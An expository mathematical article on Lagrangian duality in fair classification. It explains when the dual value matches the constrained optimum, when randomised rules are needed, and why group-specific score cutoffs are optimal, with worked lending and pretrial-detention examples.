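# Lagrangian duality for fair classifiers: when the dual solution is optimal and when randomised rules are needed

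## The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

Fair classification aims to sort people into two classes as accurately as possible while treating groups alike by some statistical measure. Lenders face this problem when they decide which borrowers to approve, and courts face it when they decide whom to detain before trial. Mathematically, the task is to minimise the error rate subject to a constraint that holds the difference between groups at or near zero. The standard tool for such constrained problems is the Lagrange multiplier, a number that converts the constraint into a penalty added to the objective. The resulting unconstrained problem is much easier to solve, and Lagrangian duality describes how its solution relates to that of the original problem.

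### Scores, rules and risk

A lender sees an applicant's features x, such as income and payment history, and group a. It must decide whether to accept the applicant before learning the label Y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. For a court, the positive label may be a new offence and "acceptance" may mean detention, but the mathematics is the same whichever class people would rather be in. Two groups, numbered 0 and 1, are enough for the basic theory.

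*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) describes such a population with two main quantities. The group share p_a is the fraction of people in group a. The score η_a(x) is the true probability that a person in group a with features x has a positive label. The theory of optimal rules assumes the true score is known, although a real lender has to estimate it from past data.

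A rule, or classifier, is a function f(x,a) that gives the probability of accepting a person with features x in group a. If f takes only the values 0 and 1, the rule is deterministic, and the same person always gets the same answer. Otherwise it is randomised. The choice of model can also be random. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) draw one of several models at random and apply it. For any single applicant, both kinds of randomness amount to a probability of acceptance.

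The risk R(f) is the probability that the decision and the label disagree. Take one person with score η whom the rule accepts with probability f. Acceptance is a mistake with probability 1 − η and refusal is a mistake with probability η, so the chance of error is

f(1 − η) + (1 − f)η = η + f(1 − 2η).

Averaging over the population gives

R(f) = E[η_A(X)] + E[f(X,A)(1 − 2η_A(X))].

The first term is the same for every rule. The second is linear in f because each person contributes their acceptance probability times a fixed number. A lender who tosses a fair coin to choose between two rules therefore has a risk halfway between the risks of the two rules.

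### The best rule when nothing constrains it

The risk is a sum of separate contributions, so the lender can minimise it one person at a time. Accepting someone lowers the risk if their score η is above 1/2, because the factor 1 − 2η is then negative, and raises it if their score is below 1/2. The optimal rule, known as the Bayes-optimal rule, is therefore a cutoff of 1/2. Its risk is E[min(η, 1 − η)], which is the starting point in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) for estimating how much accuracy a classifier must lose to be fair.

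Randomising cannot improve on this. The error for one person is a weighted average of the error from accepting and the error from refusing, so it is never lower than the smaller of the two. If the score is 0.7, accepting is wrong 30% of the time, while accepting with probability 0.7 is wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). Accepting and refusing are equally likely to be wrong only when the score is exactly 1/2, and randomising then has no effect on the error.

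Mistakes often differ in cost; a bad loan, for example, may lose a bank far more than a good loan would have earned. Let each wrongful acceptance cost c and each wrongful refusal 1 − c. The optimal cutoff then moves from 1/2 to c. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) takes this theorem from Elkan (2001). If a bad loan costs nine times as much as a missed good one, then c = 0.9 and the bank lends only to people at least 90% likely to repay. The expected cost is still linear in f, so the results below still hold with the new cutoff.

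### Measuring the difference between groups

A single cutoff can treat groups very differently when their scores differ. Four measures of equal treatment recur in the literature.

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates in all groups. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it is similar to, but stricter than, the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, provided the acceptance rates match. And if repayment rates differ between groups, it rules out even a perfect forecast of who will repay.

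"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposed two fairness measures that a perfect forecast always satisfies. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so a lender must accept the same fraction of each group among people who would repay. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, so the lender must also accept the same fraction of each group among people who would default. Requiring only equal false positive rates is called predictive equality. For a court, this means detaining the same share of each group among defendants who would not have reoffended.

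For each single-rate measure, the disparity D(f) is the rate in group 1 minus the rate in group 0, so it can be positive or negative. Equalised odds has two disparities, one for each rate.

These disparities are also linear in f. For example, the true positive rate in group a is the fraction of the population that is in group a, has a positive label and is accepted, divided by p_{a,1}, the fraction that is in group a and has a positive label. The numerator is linear in f and the denominator does not depend on f, so the rate is linear in f. Zeng and colleagues write every such disparity as D(f) = E[f(X,A)w(X,A)], where the weight w is how much accepting a given person changes the disparity.

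| Measure | Rate that must be equal | Weight w(x,a), with + for group 1 and − for group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | acceptance rate | ± 1/p_a |
| Equal opportunity | true positive rate | ± η_a(x)/p_{a,1} |
| Predictive equality | false positive rate | ± (1 − η_a(x))/p_{a,0} |
| Equalised odds | true and false positive rates | both of the two weights above, as separate constraints |

Here p_{a,0} is the fraction of people who are in group a and have a negative label. The argument works whenever the measure conditions on group and label alone. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly require this, which excludes measures such as precision among the people accepted, where the denominator depends on the classifier. Ratio constraints can still be used, because multiplying out the denominator turns a requirement such as "at least 0.8 times the other group's rate" into a linear inequality.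 Yang and colleagues treat ratios and differences in the same framework.

### The Lagrangian as a game

The lender must now minimise R(f) subject to D(f) = 0. Some rule always meets this constraint, because accepting everybody gives D(f) = 0 under all four measures. But whether to accept one applicant now depends on the decisions about all the others, so the person-by-person argument no longer applies.

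The Lagrangian restores it by putting a price λ on each unit of disparity:

L(f,λ) = R(f) + λD(f).

Imagine two players. One picks the rule f and wants L to be low. The other picks the price λ and wants L to be high. Suppose the rule comes first, and that its disparity is 0.02. The second player can answer with λ = 1,000 and add 20 to the total, or with λ = 1,000,000 and add 20,000, and so on without limit. A negative disparity invites a large negative price. Only a rule with zero disparity leaves the second player nothing to work with, and then L is just R(f). So the first player, looking ahead, must choose the least risky rule among those with zero disparity. As Rosenberg, in *Extreme Abridgement of Boyd and Vandenberghe's Convex Optimization*, puts it in symbols, the constrained problem is the same as

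min over f of [ max over λ of L(f,λ) ].

Now reverse the order of play. The second player announces a price, and the first responds with a Lagrangian minimiser, a rule with the lowest L at that price. Write g(λ) for that lowest value. Choosing the price that makes g(λ) as high as possible is the dual problem:

max over λ of [ min over f of L(f,λ) ].

The dual problem is much easier to solve. Once λ is fixed, no constraint remains and L is again a sum of separate contributions, so we minimise it by accepting a person whenever 1 − 2η_a(x) + λw(x,a) is negative. The function g is also concave, because it is the minimum of a family of straight lines in λ, so any local maximum is a global maximum.

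How does the dual value compare with the constrained optimum? Take any price λ and any rule h with D(h) = 0. Then

g(λ) = min over f of L(f,λ) ≤ L(h,λ) = R(h).

This holds for every λ and every such h, so the highest value on the left cannot exceed the lowest on the right. This result is called weak duality. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, gives much the same proof. The proof does not assume convexity, so it also covers deterministic rules and neural networks. The duality gap is the constrained optimum minus the dual optimum, and it is never negative. Strong duality means that the gap is zero and an optimal multiplier exists, and it requires further conditions on the set of rules.

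An invented lender makes this concrete. The two groups are of equal size. Scores in group 1 are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, and in group 0 between 0 and 0.8. With a cutoff of 1/2 for everyone, the lender accepts 62.5% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 0, and errs 28.75% of the time. Now impose demographic parity. At price λ the best response is a cutoff of 1/2 + λ for group 1 and 1/2 − λ for group 0. (This holds over the whole range of prices that matters here.) The disparity of that response is 0.25 − 2.5λ and its risk is 0.2875 + 1.25λ², so

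g(λ) = 0.2875 + 0.25λ − 1.25λ².

Setting λ = 0.05 gives g = 0.297. By weak duality, no rule of any kind that satisfies demographic parity in this population can err less than 29.7% of the time. This bound holds even though λ = 0.05 does not maximise g, which reaches its maximum of 0.30 at λ = 0.1. The rule that minimises the Lagrangian at λ = 0.1 has cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.4, accepts half of each group, and errs exactly 30% of the time. It satisfies demographic parity and its error rate equals the lower bound, so it is optimal and the duality gap is zero.

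### Saddle points and prices

The pair in this example, with cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.4 and a price of 0.1, is a saddle point: neither player gains by changing their choice alone. In symbols, f⋆ and λ⋆ form a saddle point if

L(f⋆,λ) ≤ L(f⋆,λ⋆) ≤ L(f,λ⋆) for every f and every λ.

A saddle point always solves the constrained problem. The University of Washington lecture notes *Convex Optimization, Saddle Point Theory, and Lagrangian Duality* give the argument. If D(f⋆) were nonzero, a large enough λ of the same sign would violate the left-hand inequality, so f⋆ must satisfy the constraint. The right-hand inequality then gives R(f⋆) ≤ R(f) + λ⋆D(f). For any rule f with zero disparity, the last term is zero, so R(f⋆) ≤ R(f).

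The converse does not always hold. A rule that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier λ⋆ is not necessarily f⋆, because several rules may tie for the minimum and some of them may violate the constraint. Choosing a minimiser arbitrarily can therefore produce an unfair rule.

Suppose the lender may leave a disparity of up to ε. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that, if strong duality holds and the optimal value changes smoothly with ε, the multiplier equals the rate at which that value falls as the constraint loosens. Economists call this rate a shadow price. In the example, the lowest risk at tolerance ε is 0.2875 + 1.25(0.1 − 0.4ε)², and its slope at ε = 0 is −0.1, or minus the multiplier. Allowing a disparity of five percentage points lowers the risk from 30% to 29.55%.

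At that looser tolerance the multiplier is only 0.08. Zeng and colleagues prove that for any linear disparity the curve of lowest risk against tolerance is convex, so the multiplier falls as the permitted disparity grows. Removing the last part of a disparity adds the most risk, while removing the first part adds little because the lender changes its decisions only for people whose scores are close to 1/2.

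Sharma and colleagues show that under demographic parity, a search for the Lagrange multiplier never needs to go beyond the larger group's share of the population, which is 0.5 in the example. By that point, the cutoff for that group has reached 0 or 1. Bisection between zero and this limit will find the multiplier, with the sign set by which group the unconstrained rule favours.

### Equalities and tolerances

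For an exact equality, D(f) = 0, the multiplier λ may have either sign, because the second player must be able to penalise a disparity in either direction. For a one-sided tolerance, D(f) ≤ ε, the Lagrangian becomes R(f) + λ(D(f) − ε), and λ must not be negative. A negative λ would reward the first player for exceeding the limit and penalise them for staying below it. Weak duality would also fail, because L could then be higher than R for a rule that satisfies the constraint.

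Most applications limit the disparity in both directions, −ε ≤ D(f) ≤ ε. That makes two constraints with two non-negative multipliers, λ₁ for the upper limit and λ₂ for the lower. Only their difference λ = λ₁ − λ₂ multiplies the disparity, and it can be negative, as Yang and colleagues note. There is never a reason to have both above zero, since lowering the two by the same amount leaves λ as it was and reduces what the second player forfeits for the tolerance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, accordingly arrive at a form that, for a single disparity, reads

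L(f,λ) = R(f) + λD(f) − ε|λ|.

If the unconstrained rule is already within the tolerance, the optimal multiplier is zero. When there are several disparities, as under equalised odds, each has its own multiplier, and the Lagrangian includes the sum of their penalties.

Agarwal and colleagues allow a small tolerance ε instead of requiring exact equality because rates measured on a finite sample contain error anyway. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, argue that this slack can change the solution in ways that are hard to predict, and that a very small ε can make the problem numerically unstable. They are mainly concerned with models such as neural networks, whose risk and disparity are complicated functions of the parameters. The invented lender has neither problem, since its cutoffs move smoothly from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.58 and 0.42 as ε goes from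 0 to 0.05.

For any particular case, we need to know whether the duality gap is zero, what form the optimal rule takes, and whether that rule must randomise. Randomisation is never needed to optimise the Lagrangian at a fixed multiplier, because the Lagrangian of a randomised rule is an average over the deterministic rules it mixes, and at least one of them does as well or better. It may still be needed to satisfy the constraint. If two deterministic rules tie at the optimal multiplier, one with a disparity above zero and the other below, reaching zero may require mixing them.

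## When the dual value equals the constrained optimum

A plot of the rules the lender may use shows when mixing them helps. Each rule is a point, with its disparity on the horizontal axis and its risk on the vertical axis. The rules that satisfy the constraint lie on the vertical line at zero disparity, and the constrained optimum is the height of the lowest point on that line.

### The gap as a distance

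For a given multiplier λ, all rules with the same Lagrangian value lie on a straight line of slope −λ, which crosses zero disparity at a height equal to that value. If a line of this slope is raised from far below the points, the first point it touches is a Lagrangian minimiser, and the line then crosses zero disparity at height g(λ). Solving the dual problem means tilting the line, while keeping every point on or above it, until this crossing is as high as possible.

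The lower convex envelope of the points is the highest convex curve that has no point below it. Its height at zero disparity is the highest the crossing can get, and this is the dual value. The duality gap is therefore the vertical distance from the envelope up to the lowest point at zero disparity.

Suppose a lender has only three models. Model A has a disparity of −0.1 and a risk of 0.20, model B has a disparity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.24, and model C has no disparity and a risk of 0.30. Only C satisfies the zero-disparity constraint, so the constrained optimum is 0.30. The line from A to B passes below C, with a risk of 0.22 at zero disparity, so the dual value is 0.22 and the duality gap is 0.08. Its slope is 0.2, so the optimal multiplier is −0.2.

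No value of λ makes model C minimise the Lagrangian. Model A minimises it when λ is above −0.2, model B minimises it when λ is below −0.2, and the two tie at −0.2. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* describes this limitation for arbitrary functions on arbitrary sets. The method may fail to find a solution, but it is "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one. If a line touches the points from below at a rule with zero disparity, no other rule with zero disparity can lie lower.

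A line lies below a set of points exactly when it lies below all their weighted averages. Adding these averages to the set, which makes it convex, therefore leaves the dual problem unchanged. Lemaréchal and Renaud (2001), in *A geometric study of duality gaps, with applications*, use this kind of convexification to turn a nonconvex problem into a convex one with the same dual. For the lender, the convexified problem is to choose among all lotteries over A, B and C.

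### Randomised rules and the minimax theorem

If the lender chooses between A and B with equal probability, the disparities cancel and the risk is 0.22, which is the dual value. A lottery that uses B with probability t and A otherwise lies a fraction t of the way along the segment from A to B, because its risk and disparity are linear in t. Lotteries over all the permitted rules fill the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the original points. The lower boundary of the hull is the envelope, so the risk of the best fair lottery equals the dual value.

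The minimax theorem gives the same result for the game. *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) describes von Neumann's 1928 version, in which each player chooses from a finite-dimensional simplex, which we can think of as the set of all lotteries over a finite list of options. If the payoff is linear in each player's choice, a saddle point exists and the order of play does not affect the value. The lender with three models fits this description, but the other player does not, because the Lagrange multiplier it chooses can be any real number.

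Sion's own theorem covers this case. It has three conditions:

- Both players choose from convex sets, and at least one of the sets is compact (roughly, closed and bounded).
- The first player's choices that keep the payoff below any given level form a convex set, and so do the second player's choices that keep it above any given level.
- As a player's choices approach a limit, the payoff at the limit may suddenly improve for that player but may not suddenly worsen.

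Under these conditions the minimum of the maximum equals the maximum of the minimum. Sion also shows that the equality can fail without the continuity condition, using a payoff on the unit square that takes only the values 0 and 1. In that game the player who moves second can always get the value they prefer, so the minimum of the maximum is 1 and the maximum of the minimum is 0.

The Lagrangian satisfies all three conditions if the lender may use every randomised rule. It is linear in f and in λ, and the average of two randomised rules is another randomised rule. *Relations Among Certain Ranges of Vector Measures* (Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) proves a theorem which implies that the points of all randomised rules form a compact convex set, whether or not the population has atoms, so the first player can pick a point from this set directly. Compactness also ensures that some rule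 attains the lowest risk at zero disparity. Deterministic rules violate the convexity condition, because averaging a rule that accepts someone with a rule that refuses them gives a rule that accepts them with probability one half.

Agarwal and colleagues make the set of multipliers compact as well, by capping their sum at a bound B. This limits the penalty the second player can impose for a violation, so the solution may be slightly unfair. The first player's loss is at least Bv for a rule that exceeds the permitted disparity by v, and at most 1 for a rule within the limit, so v is at most 1/B. The violation disappears once B exceeds the size of an optimal multiplier, because each unit of excess disparity then adds more in penalty than it saves in error.

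### Deterministic rules when there are no atoms

Lotteries become unnecessary if the lender can divide people finely enough by their features. Suppose a rule accepts people in group 1 with probability 1/2 if their scores lie between 0.55 and 0.65, and scores are spread evenly over this range. The lender could instead accept everyone in the group between 0.575 and 0.625 and refuse the rest of the range. This still accepts half of them, with an average score of 0.6. Within a group, the risk and all four disparities depend only on how many people the rule accepts and on the sum of their scores, so the deterministic rule has the same risk and disparity as the lottery.

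The same method works when scores are spread unevenly. We can divide the region into small cells of people from the same group with almost the same score. If the lottery accepts 30% of these people, a deterministic rule can accept 30% of each cell, chosen by a trivial detail such as the last digits of their income. Its risk and disparity approach those of the lottery as the cells get smaller. This only works if people in the same cell differ in some feature. If 10% of all applicants have identical features, a deterministic rule has to accept all of them or none.

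An exact match is possible because of a theorem of Liapounoff (now usually spelled Lyapunov) that goes back to *Sur les fonctions-vecteurs complètement additives* (1940). The theorem concerns finitely many measures, each of which assigns a number to every set of people. In the lender's case, one measure gives the amount that accepting those people adds to the risk, and another gives the amount it adds to the disparity. According to the summary in *The Range of a Vector-Valued Measure* (Uhl, 1969), the attainable combinations of values form a compact set, which is also convex if there are no atoms. The lender can accept nobody or everybody in any region of the population, so by convexity every point in between is also attainable. For example, some subset of the region contributes exactly 30% of the region's risk term and exactly 30% of its disparity term.

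Dvoretzky and colleagues use this to remove randomisation from any rule. Only deterministic rules produce the corners of the convex set. If a rule randomises for a positive fraction of people, the lender can shift their acceptance probabilities slightly up or down, and the original point lies midway between the two results, so it is not a corner. Every other point is a mixture of finitely many corners, so a rule with finitely many acceptance probabilities can produce it. These probabilities divide the population into finitely many regions. If there are no atoms, Lyapunov's theorem lets the lender split each region into accepted and rejected people in the right proportion, so deterministic rules reach every point that randomised rules reach.

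The deterministic rule can also be chosen so that it never takes an action to which the randomised rule gave zero probability, as Dvoretzky and colleagues show in a remark after the theorem. The replacement can therefore change outcomes only for people whose decisions were randomised. Their theorem covers a finite number of possible decisions, which is enough for a lender. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2005), in *On Dvoretzky–Wald–Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions*, extend it to very general sets of decisions and to arbitrary measurable losses.

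For fair classification, these results require two conditions. First, the number of constraints must be finite. Uhl recounts that in 1945 Lyapunov found a counterexample in infinitely many dimensions. The results therefore cover any finite number of groups and error rates, but a separate constraint for every possible value of a continuous attribute would need a different argument. Second, the lender must be free to use the features that distinguish applicants. If the rule uses only the score, applicants with tied scores form an atom even if they differ in other features.

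The set of permitted rules must also be decomposable, meaning that if two rules are permitted, so is any rule that applies one to part of the population and the other to the rest. Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis (2023), in *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning*, prove strong duality for decomposable sets, provided that there are no atoms and that some rule satisfies the constraints with room to spare. They drop an earlier requirement that the set also be convex and closed. This is useful here because deterministic classifiers form a decomposable set that is not convex. Using one yes-or-no rule for some people and another for the rest gives a yes-or-no rule, but averaging the two generally does not. The theorem allows discontinuous losses, such as the 0-or-1 loss from a wrong decision. The lender can also replace the average loss with a measure such as conditional value-at-risk,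 which is the average loss over the worst cases.

*Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming* (2022) explains that once Lyapunov's theorem has established convexity, strong duality follows from the supporting hyperplane theorem. This theorem guarantees that every boundary point of a convex set lies on a line with the whole set on one side. The paper also warns that decomposable sets contain arbitrarily complex rules, so the solutions may be hard to interpret. The rule above is a mild example, since it accepts an applicant with a score of 0.6 and refuses one with a score of 0.64. Models with a fixed number of parameters do not form decomposable sets, so Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, need further arguments for the models people train in practice.

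### Problems that are already convex

Neither randomised rules nor a population without atoms is needed for a zero duality gap if the lender chooses a model's parameters from a convex set, the risk is convex in those parameters, and the disparity is linear in them. Averaging the parameters of two models then gives a model whose disparity is the average of the two disparities and whose risk is no higher than the average of the two risks. Its point therefore lies on or below the segment between the original two points, so the lower boundary of the set is convex and the gap is zero.

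One example is logistic regression, which has a convex loss, with the constraint that the fitted linear function of the features has the same average in both groups. The disparity D must be linear, not merely convex, because limiting it in both directions constrains both D and −D, which are both convex only if D is linear.

But this problem differs from the lender's. Acceptance rates are not linear in a model's parameters, because a person's decision flips as soon as a change in the parameters pushes them over the cutoff. People often replace the error rate with a smooth convex loss, and there is a well-developed theory of when that is harmless. Rahimi and colleagues point out that it does not generally extend to constraints on false positive rates or equalised odds. Even when the convexified problem has zero duality gap, its solution can violate the original constraint or sacrifice more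 accuracy than the constraint requires.

### Equal values, optimal multipliers and feasible minimisers

Three distinct claims about duality are easy to confuse: that the dual value equals the constrained optimum, that some multiplier attains the dual value, and that a given Lagrangian minimiser at that multiplier solves the constrained problem. The three-model lender has an optimal multiplier of −0.2, although its dual value and constrained optimum differ by 0.08.

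The values can also agree when no optimal multiplier exists. Suppose that no rule has a negative disparity, and that the lowest risk at disparity d is 0.3 − √d for d between 0 and 0.04. This curve is convex, and at zero disparity its height is 0.3. For λ of at least 2.5, the lowest Lagrangian is

g(λ) = 0.3 − 1/(4λ).

This approaches 0.3 as λ grows but never reaches it. The curve is vertical at d = 0, so any line with finite slope through its endpoint there passes above part of the curve.

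An optimal multiplier can fail to exist only when zero is at the edge of the range of attainable disparities. If the set of attainable pairs of disparity and risk is convex, and some rules have positive disparity and others negative, then a line that touches the set from below at zero disparity cannot be vertical, and its slope gives an optimal multiplier. For a one-sided limit, D(f) ≤ ε, the corresponding requirement is Slater's condition, that some rule has a disparity strictly below ε.

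Fair classification usually meets these requirements. Reversing all of a rule's decisions turns each rate r into 1 − r and changes the sign of the disparity, so D(1 − f) = −D(f). If the lender may use the reverse of every permitted rule, the attainable disparities are symmetric around zero. Zero then lies inside their range, unless every rule has zero disparity, in which case the constraint rules nothing out. The same argument applies to the pair of disparities under equalised odds. With randomised rules, strong duality therefore holds for all four measures, even when the constraint is an exact equality.

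Zhang and colleagues get a similar result for problems with any number of classes. They assume only that some rule has exactly zero disparity and that the tolerance is positive, so that rule is strictly within the limit. They find an optimal randomised rule that chooses only among the classes that tie at the optimal multiplier. They do not need continuous scores, which earlier work on these problems typically assumed.

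Rules far from zero disparity also limit how large the multiplier can be. The earlier lender with evenly spread scores could accept everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1. This rule has a disparity of −1 and a risk of 0.60. A line that passes at or below that point and crosses zero disparity at the optimal risk of 0.30 can fall by at most 0.30 per unit of disparity. The optimal multiplier is therefore at most 0.3, and its actual value was 0.1.

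Even when strong duality holds, the third claim can fail because of a tie. If the three-model lender may choose a model by lottery, the duality gap is zero, but the two models that tie at −0.2 both violate the constraint, and the solution is to choose between them by coin toss.

When the constraint is an inequality, a minimiser of the Lagrangian may satisfy it and still not be optimal. Suppose the lender requires only that the disparity not be negative. The best lottery is still the coin toss, with a risk of 0.22, and the multiplier is 0.2 per unit of disparity below zero. Model B minimises the Lagrangian at this multiplier and satisfies the constraint, but its risk is 0.24. The excess of 0.02 equals the multiplier times B's slack of 0.1.

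Complementary slackness rules this out. It requires that, for each constraint, either the price is zero or the rule uses up the limit exactly. Suppose f minimises the Lagrangian at λ, satisfies the limit D(f) ≤ ε, and has λ(D(f) − ε) = 0. Then

R(f) = R(f) + λ(D(f) − ε) = g(λ),

and by weak duality no rule within the limit has a lower risk than g(λ). So f is optimal. This argument does not assume a zero gap; finding such an f and λ proves that the gap is zero. For an equality constraint, the condition reduces to D(f) = 0.

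### Kinks in the dual function

The lender can use the shape of g at its maximum to check whether the minimisers there are feasible. Each rule f gives a straight line R(f) + λD(f), whose slope in λ is the rule's disparity, and g is the minimum of these lines at each λ. If only one rule minimises the Lagrangian at λ, and g is smooth there, the slope of g is that rule's disparity. At a smooth maximum the slope is zero, so the minimiser has zero disparity and is optimal. This holds for the lender with evenly spread scores, which is why the best response at λ = 0.1 was fair.

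With models A, B and C, the dual function has a kink instead:

g(λ) = 0.24 + 0.1λ for λ below −0.2, and g(λ) = 0.20 − 0.1λ for λ above it.

The slope of g jumps at the kink from B's disparity of 0.1 to A's disparity of −0.1 and never equals zero. A small error in the multiplier will switch the lender from one unfair model to the other. In the original picture, the kink corresponds to the straight stretch of the envelope between A and B. Many lines can touch a corner of the envelope, however, so if a corner lies at zero disparity, every multiplier in an interval is optimal and the top of g is flat.

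When the lender may use any rule, two Lagrangian minimisers can disagree only about people for whom 1 − 2η + λw is zero, since everyone else has a single best decision. A kink in the dual function therefore requires this quantity to be zero for a positive fraction of the population at the same λ. Even then, if these people differ in other features, the lender can avoid randomising by splitting them as in Lyapunov's theorem. If they do not differ, deterministic rules may leave a duality gap, which can reach 1/8 in a simple population with tied scores. Rahimi and colleagues likewise find that a deterministic model suffices if the dual function is differentiable at its maximum, though their proof for models learned from data needs further conditions.

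### How many rules a mixture needs

Agarwal and colleagues note that an optimal lottery gives positive probability only to rules that minimise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, since any other rule would raise the average Lagrangian. With one disparity, the lender can look among these minimisers for one rule with disparity of at least zero and another with disparity of at most zero. If the disparities are 0.02 and −0.06, using the first rule three quarters of the time and the second one quarter of the time makes the average disparity zero.

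With m disparities, m + 1 rules always suffice. The proof is a version of Carathéodory's argument about convex sets. If a lottery uses more than m + 1 rules, some nonzero set of changes to its probabilities adds up to zero and leaves all m disparities the same, because these requirements are m + 1 linear equations in more than m + 1 unknowns. The opposite changes also satisfy the equations, so we can choose a direction that does not raise the risk. We move the probabilities in that direction until one of them reaches zero, then drop that rule. The lottery now has one rule fewer, the same disparities and no higher risk. We repeat this until m + 1 rules remain.

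Carathéodory's theorem, applied directly to the points in the picture, would give m + 2 rules, because each point has m disparities and one risk. The lender needs at most m + 1, because the mixture's risk only has to be no higher than before. With two groups, demographic parity needs a mixture of at most two rules, and equalised odds at most three. Demographic parity across four groups imposes three separate equalities, so it needs at most four rules. A disparity with a two-sided tolerance still counts as one disparity.

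## Pretrial risk scores: one cutoff for each group

Before a trial, a US judge must decide whether to detain or release the defendant. Many judges consult an algorithm such as COMPAS, which uses more than 100 factors to give each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) asked which detention rule best protects the public while treating racial groups alike. They proved that the best rule has a separate cutoff for each group, and they used records from Broward County, Florida, to estimate how much each fairness measure reduces public safety.

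The court knows each defendant's group, the scores have no atoms, and the fairness requirement is a single linear constraint. The duality gap is therefore zero, and the Lagrangian minimiser at the optimal multiplier solves the original problem without randomisation.

### From the court's utility to two cutoffs

The positive label is now a violent crime that the defendant would commit if released, and f is the probability of detention. Corbett-Davies and colleagues define the utility of a rule as the crime it prevents minus the cost of the detentions:

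u(f) = E[f(X,A)(η_A(X) − c)].

The constant c is the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. If c = 0.2, detaining five people is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one violent crime. Since u and the cost-weighted risk introduced earlier add up to a constant, maximising u is equivalent to minimising that risk, and the unconstrained cutoff is again c. The formula treats all violent crimes as equally harmful and all detentions as equally costly, and leaves out long-term effects.

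Setting c = 1/2 brings back the ordinary error rate and keeps the algebra short. At price λ, the Lagrangian minimiser accepts a person (for a court, detains them) when 1 − 2η_a(x) + λw(x,a) is negative. Under demographic parity, the weight w is 1/p_1 in group 1 and −1/p_0 in group 0, so the rule accepts

- people in group 1 if η_1(x) > 1/2 + λ/(2p_1),
- people in group 0 if η_0(x) > 1/2 − λ/(2p_0).

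One cutoff rises and the other falls. The smaller group's cutoff moves further because each acceptance changes its rate by more. If group 1 makes up a tenth of the population, its cutoff moves nine times as far as group 0's. With a different cost c, the cutoffs move away from c instead of 1/2.

Under equal opportunity, the weight also depends on the score, because only people with a positive label count towards the true positive rate. For group 1 the condition becomes 1 − 2η_1(x) + λη_1(x)/p_{1,1} < 0. Solving it, and doing the same for group 0, gives a rule that accepts

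- people in group 1 if η_1(x) > p_{1,1}/(2p_{1,1} − λ),
- people in group 0 if η_0(x) > p_{0,1}/(2p_{0,1} + λ).

These formulas apply for λ between −p_{0,1} and p_{1,1}. At either end of this range, one group's cutoff reaches 1, so the rule accepts nobody in that group. The same steps for predictive equality give cutoffs of (p_{1,0} + λ)/(2p_{1,0} + λ) and (p_{0,0} − λ)/(2p_{0,0} − λ).

All three measures lead to cutoffs because a person's contribution to the Lagrangian is a linear function of their score, so it changes sign at most once. The reason the rule accepts people above the cutoff rather than below it depends on the measure. Under demographic parity, the contribution always falls as the score rises. Under equal opportunity, it equals 1 at a score of zero, whatever the multiplier, so if the rule accepts anyone in a group, it accepts those with the highest scores. Under predictive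 equality, it equals −1 at a score of one, so if the rule refuses anyone, it refuses those with the lowest scores.

Under other fairness measures, a group's cutoff can be an upper limit, so that the rule accepts people with low scores and refuses people with high ones. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove this for measures based on how much a decision helps or harms the person concerned. A medical treatment, for example, may help patients who have a disease and harm those who do not. Wilms and Heitz also prove that the best trade-offs for these measures still come from deterministic group cutoffs.

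### Why no other fair rule does better

The optimality of these rules also follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a much older result in statistics. In 1933, Neyman and Pearson asked which hypothesis test is most likely to detect a real effect, given a fixed rate of false alarms. Zeng and colleagues noticed that fair classification also maximises one linear function of f while holding another fixed. They apply a generalised version of the lemma that allows several constraints.

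Let φ_0, φ_1, …, φ_m be functions of a person's features and group. The aim is to maximise E[fφ_0] over rules f with values between 0 and 1, subject to E[fφ_i] = t_i for each i from 1 to m. Suppose that a rule f⋆ satisfies these constraints and that, for some constants k_1, …, k_m,

- f⋆ = 1 wherever φ_0 > k_1φ_1 + … + k_mφ_m,
- f⋆ = 0 wherever φ_0 < k_1φ_1 + … + k_mφ_m.

Then f⋆ is optimal. It may take any value where the two sides are equal. If they are equal with probability zero, the optimum is unique. If none of the constants is negative, f⋆ is also optimal among rules that satisfy E[fφ_i] ≤ t_i.

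The proof compares f⋆ with any other rule f that meets the same constraints. The product (f⋆ − f)(φ_0 − k_1φ_1 − … − k_mφ_m) is never negative, because f⋆ is as high as possible where the second factor is positive and as low as possible where it is negative. Averaging over the population cancels the constraint terms and leaves E[f⋆φ_0] ≥ E[fφ_0].

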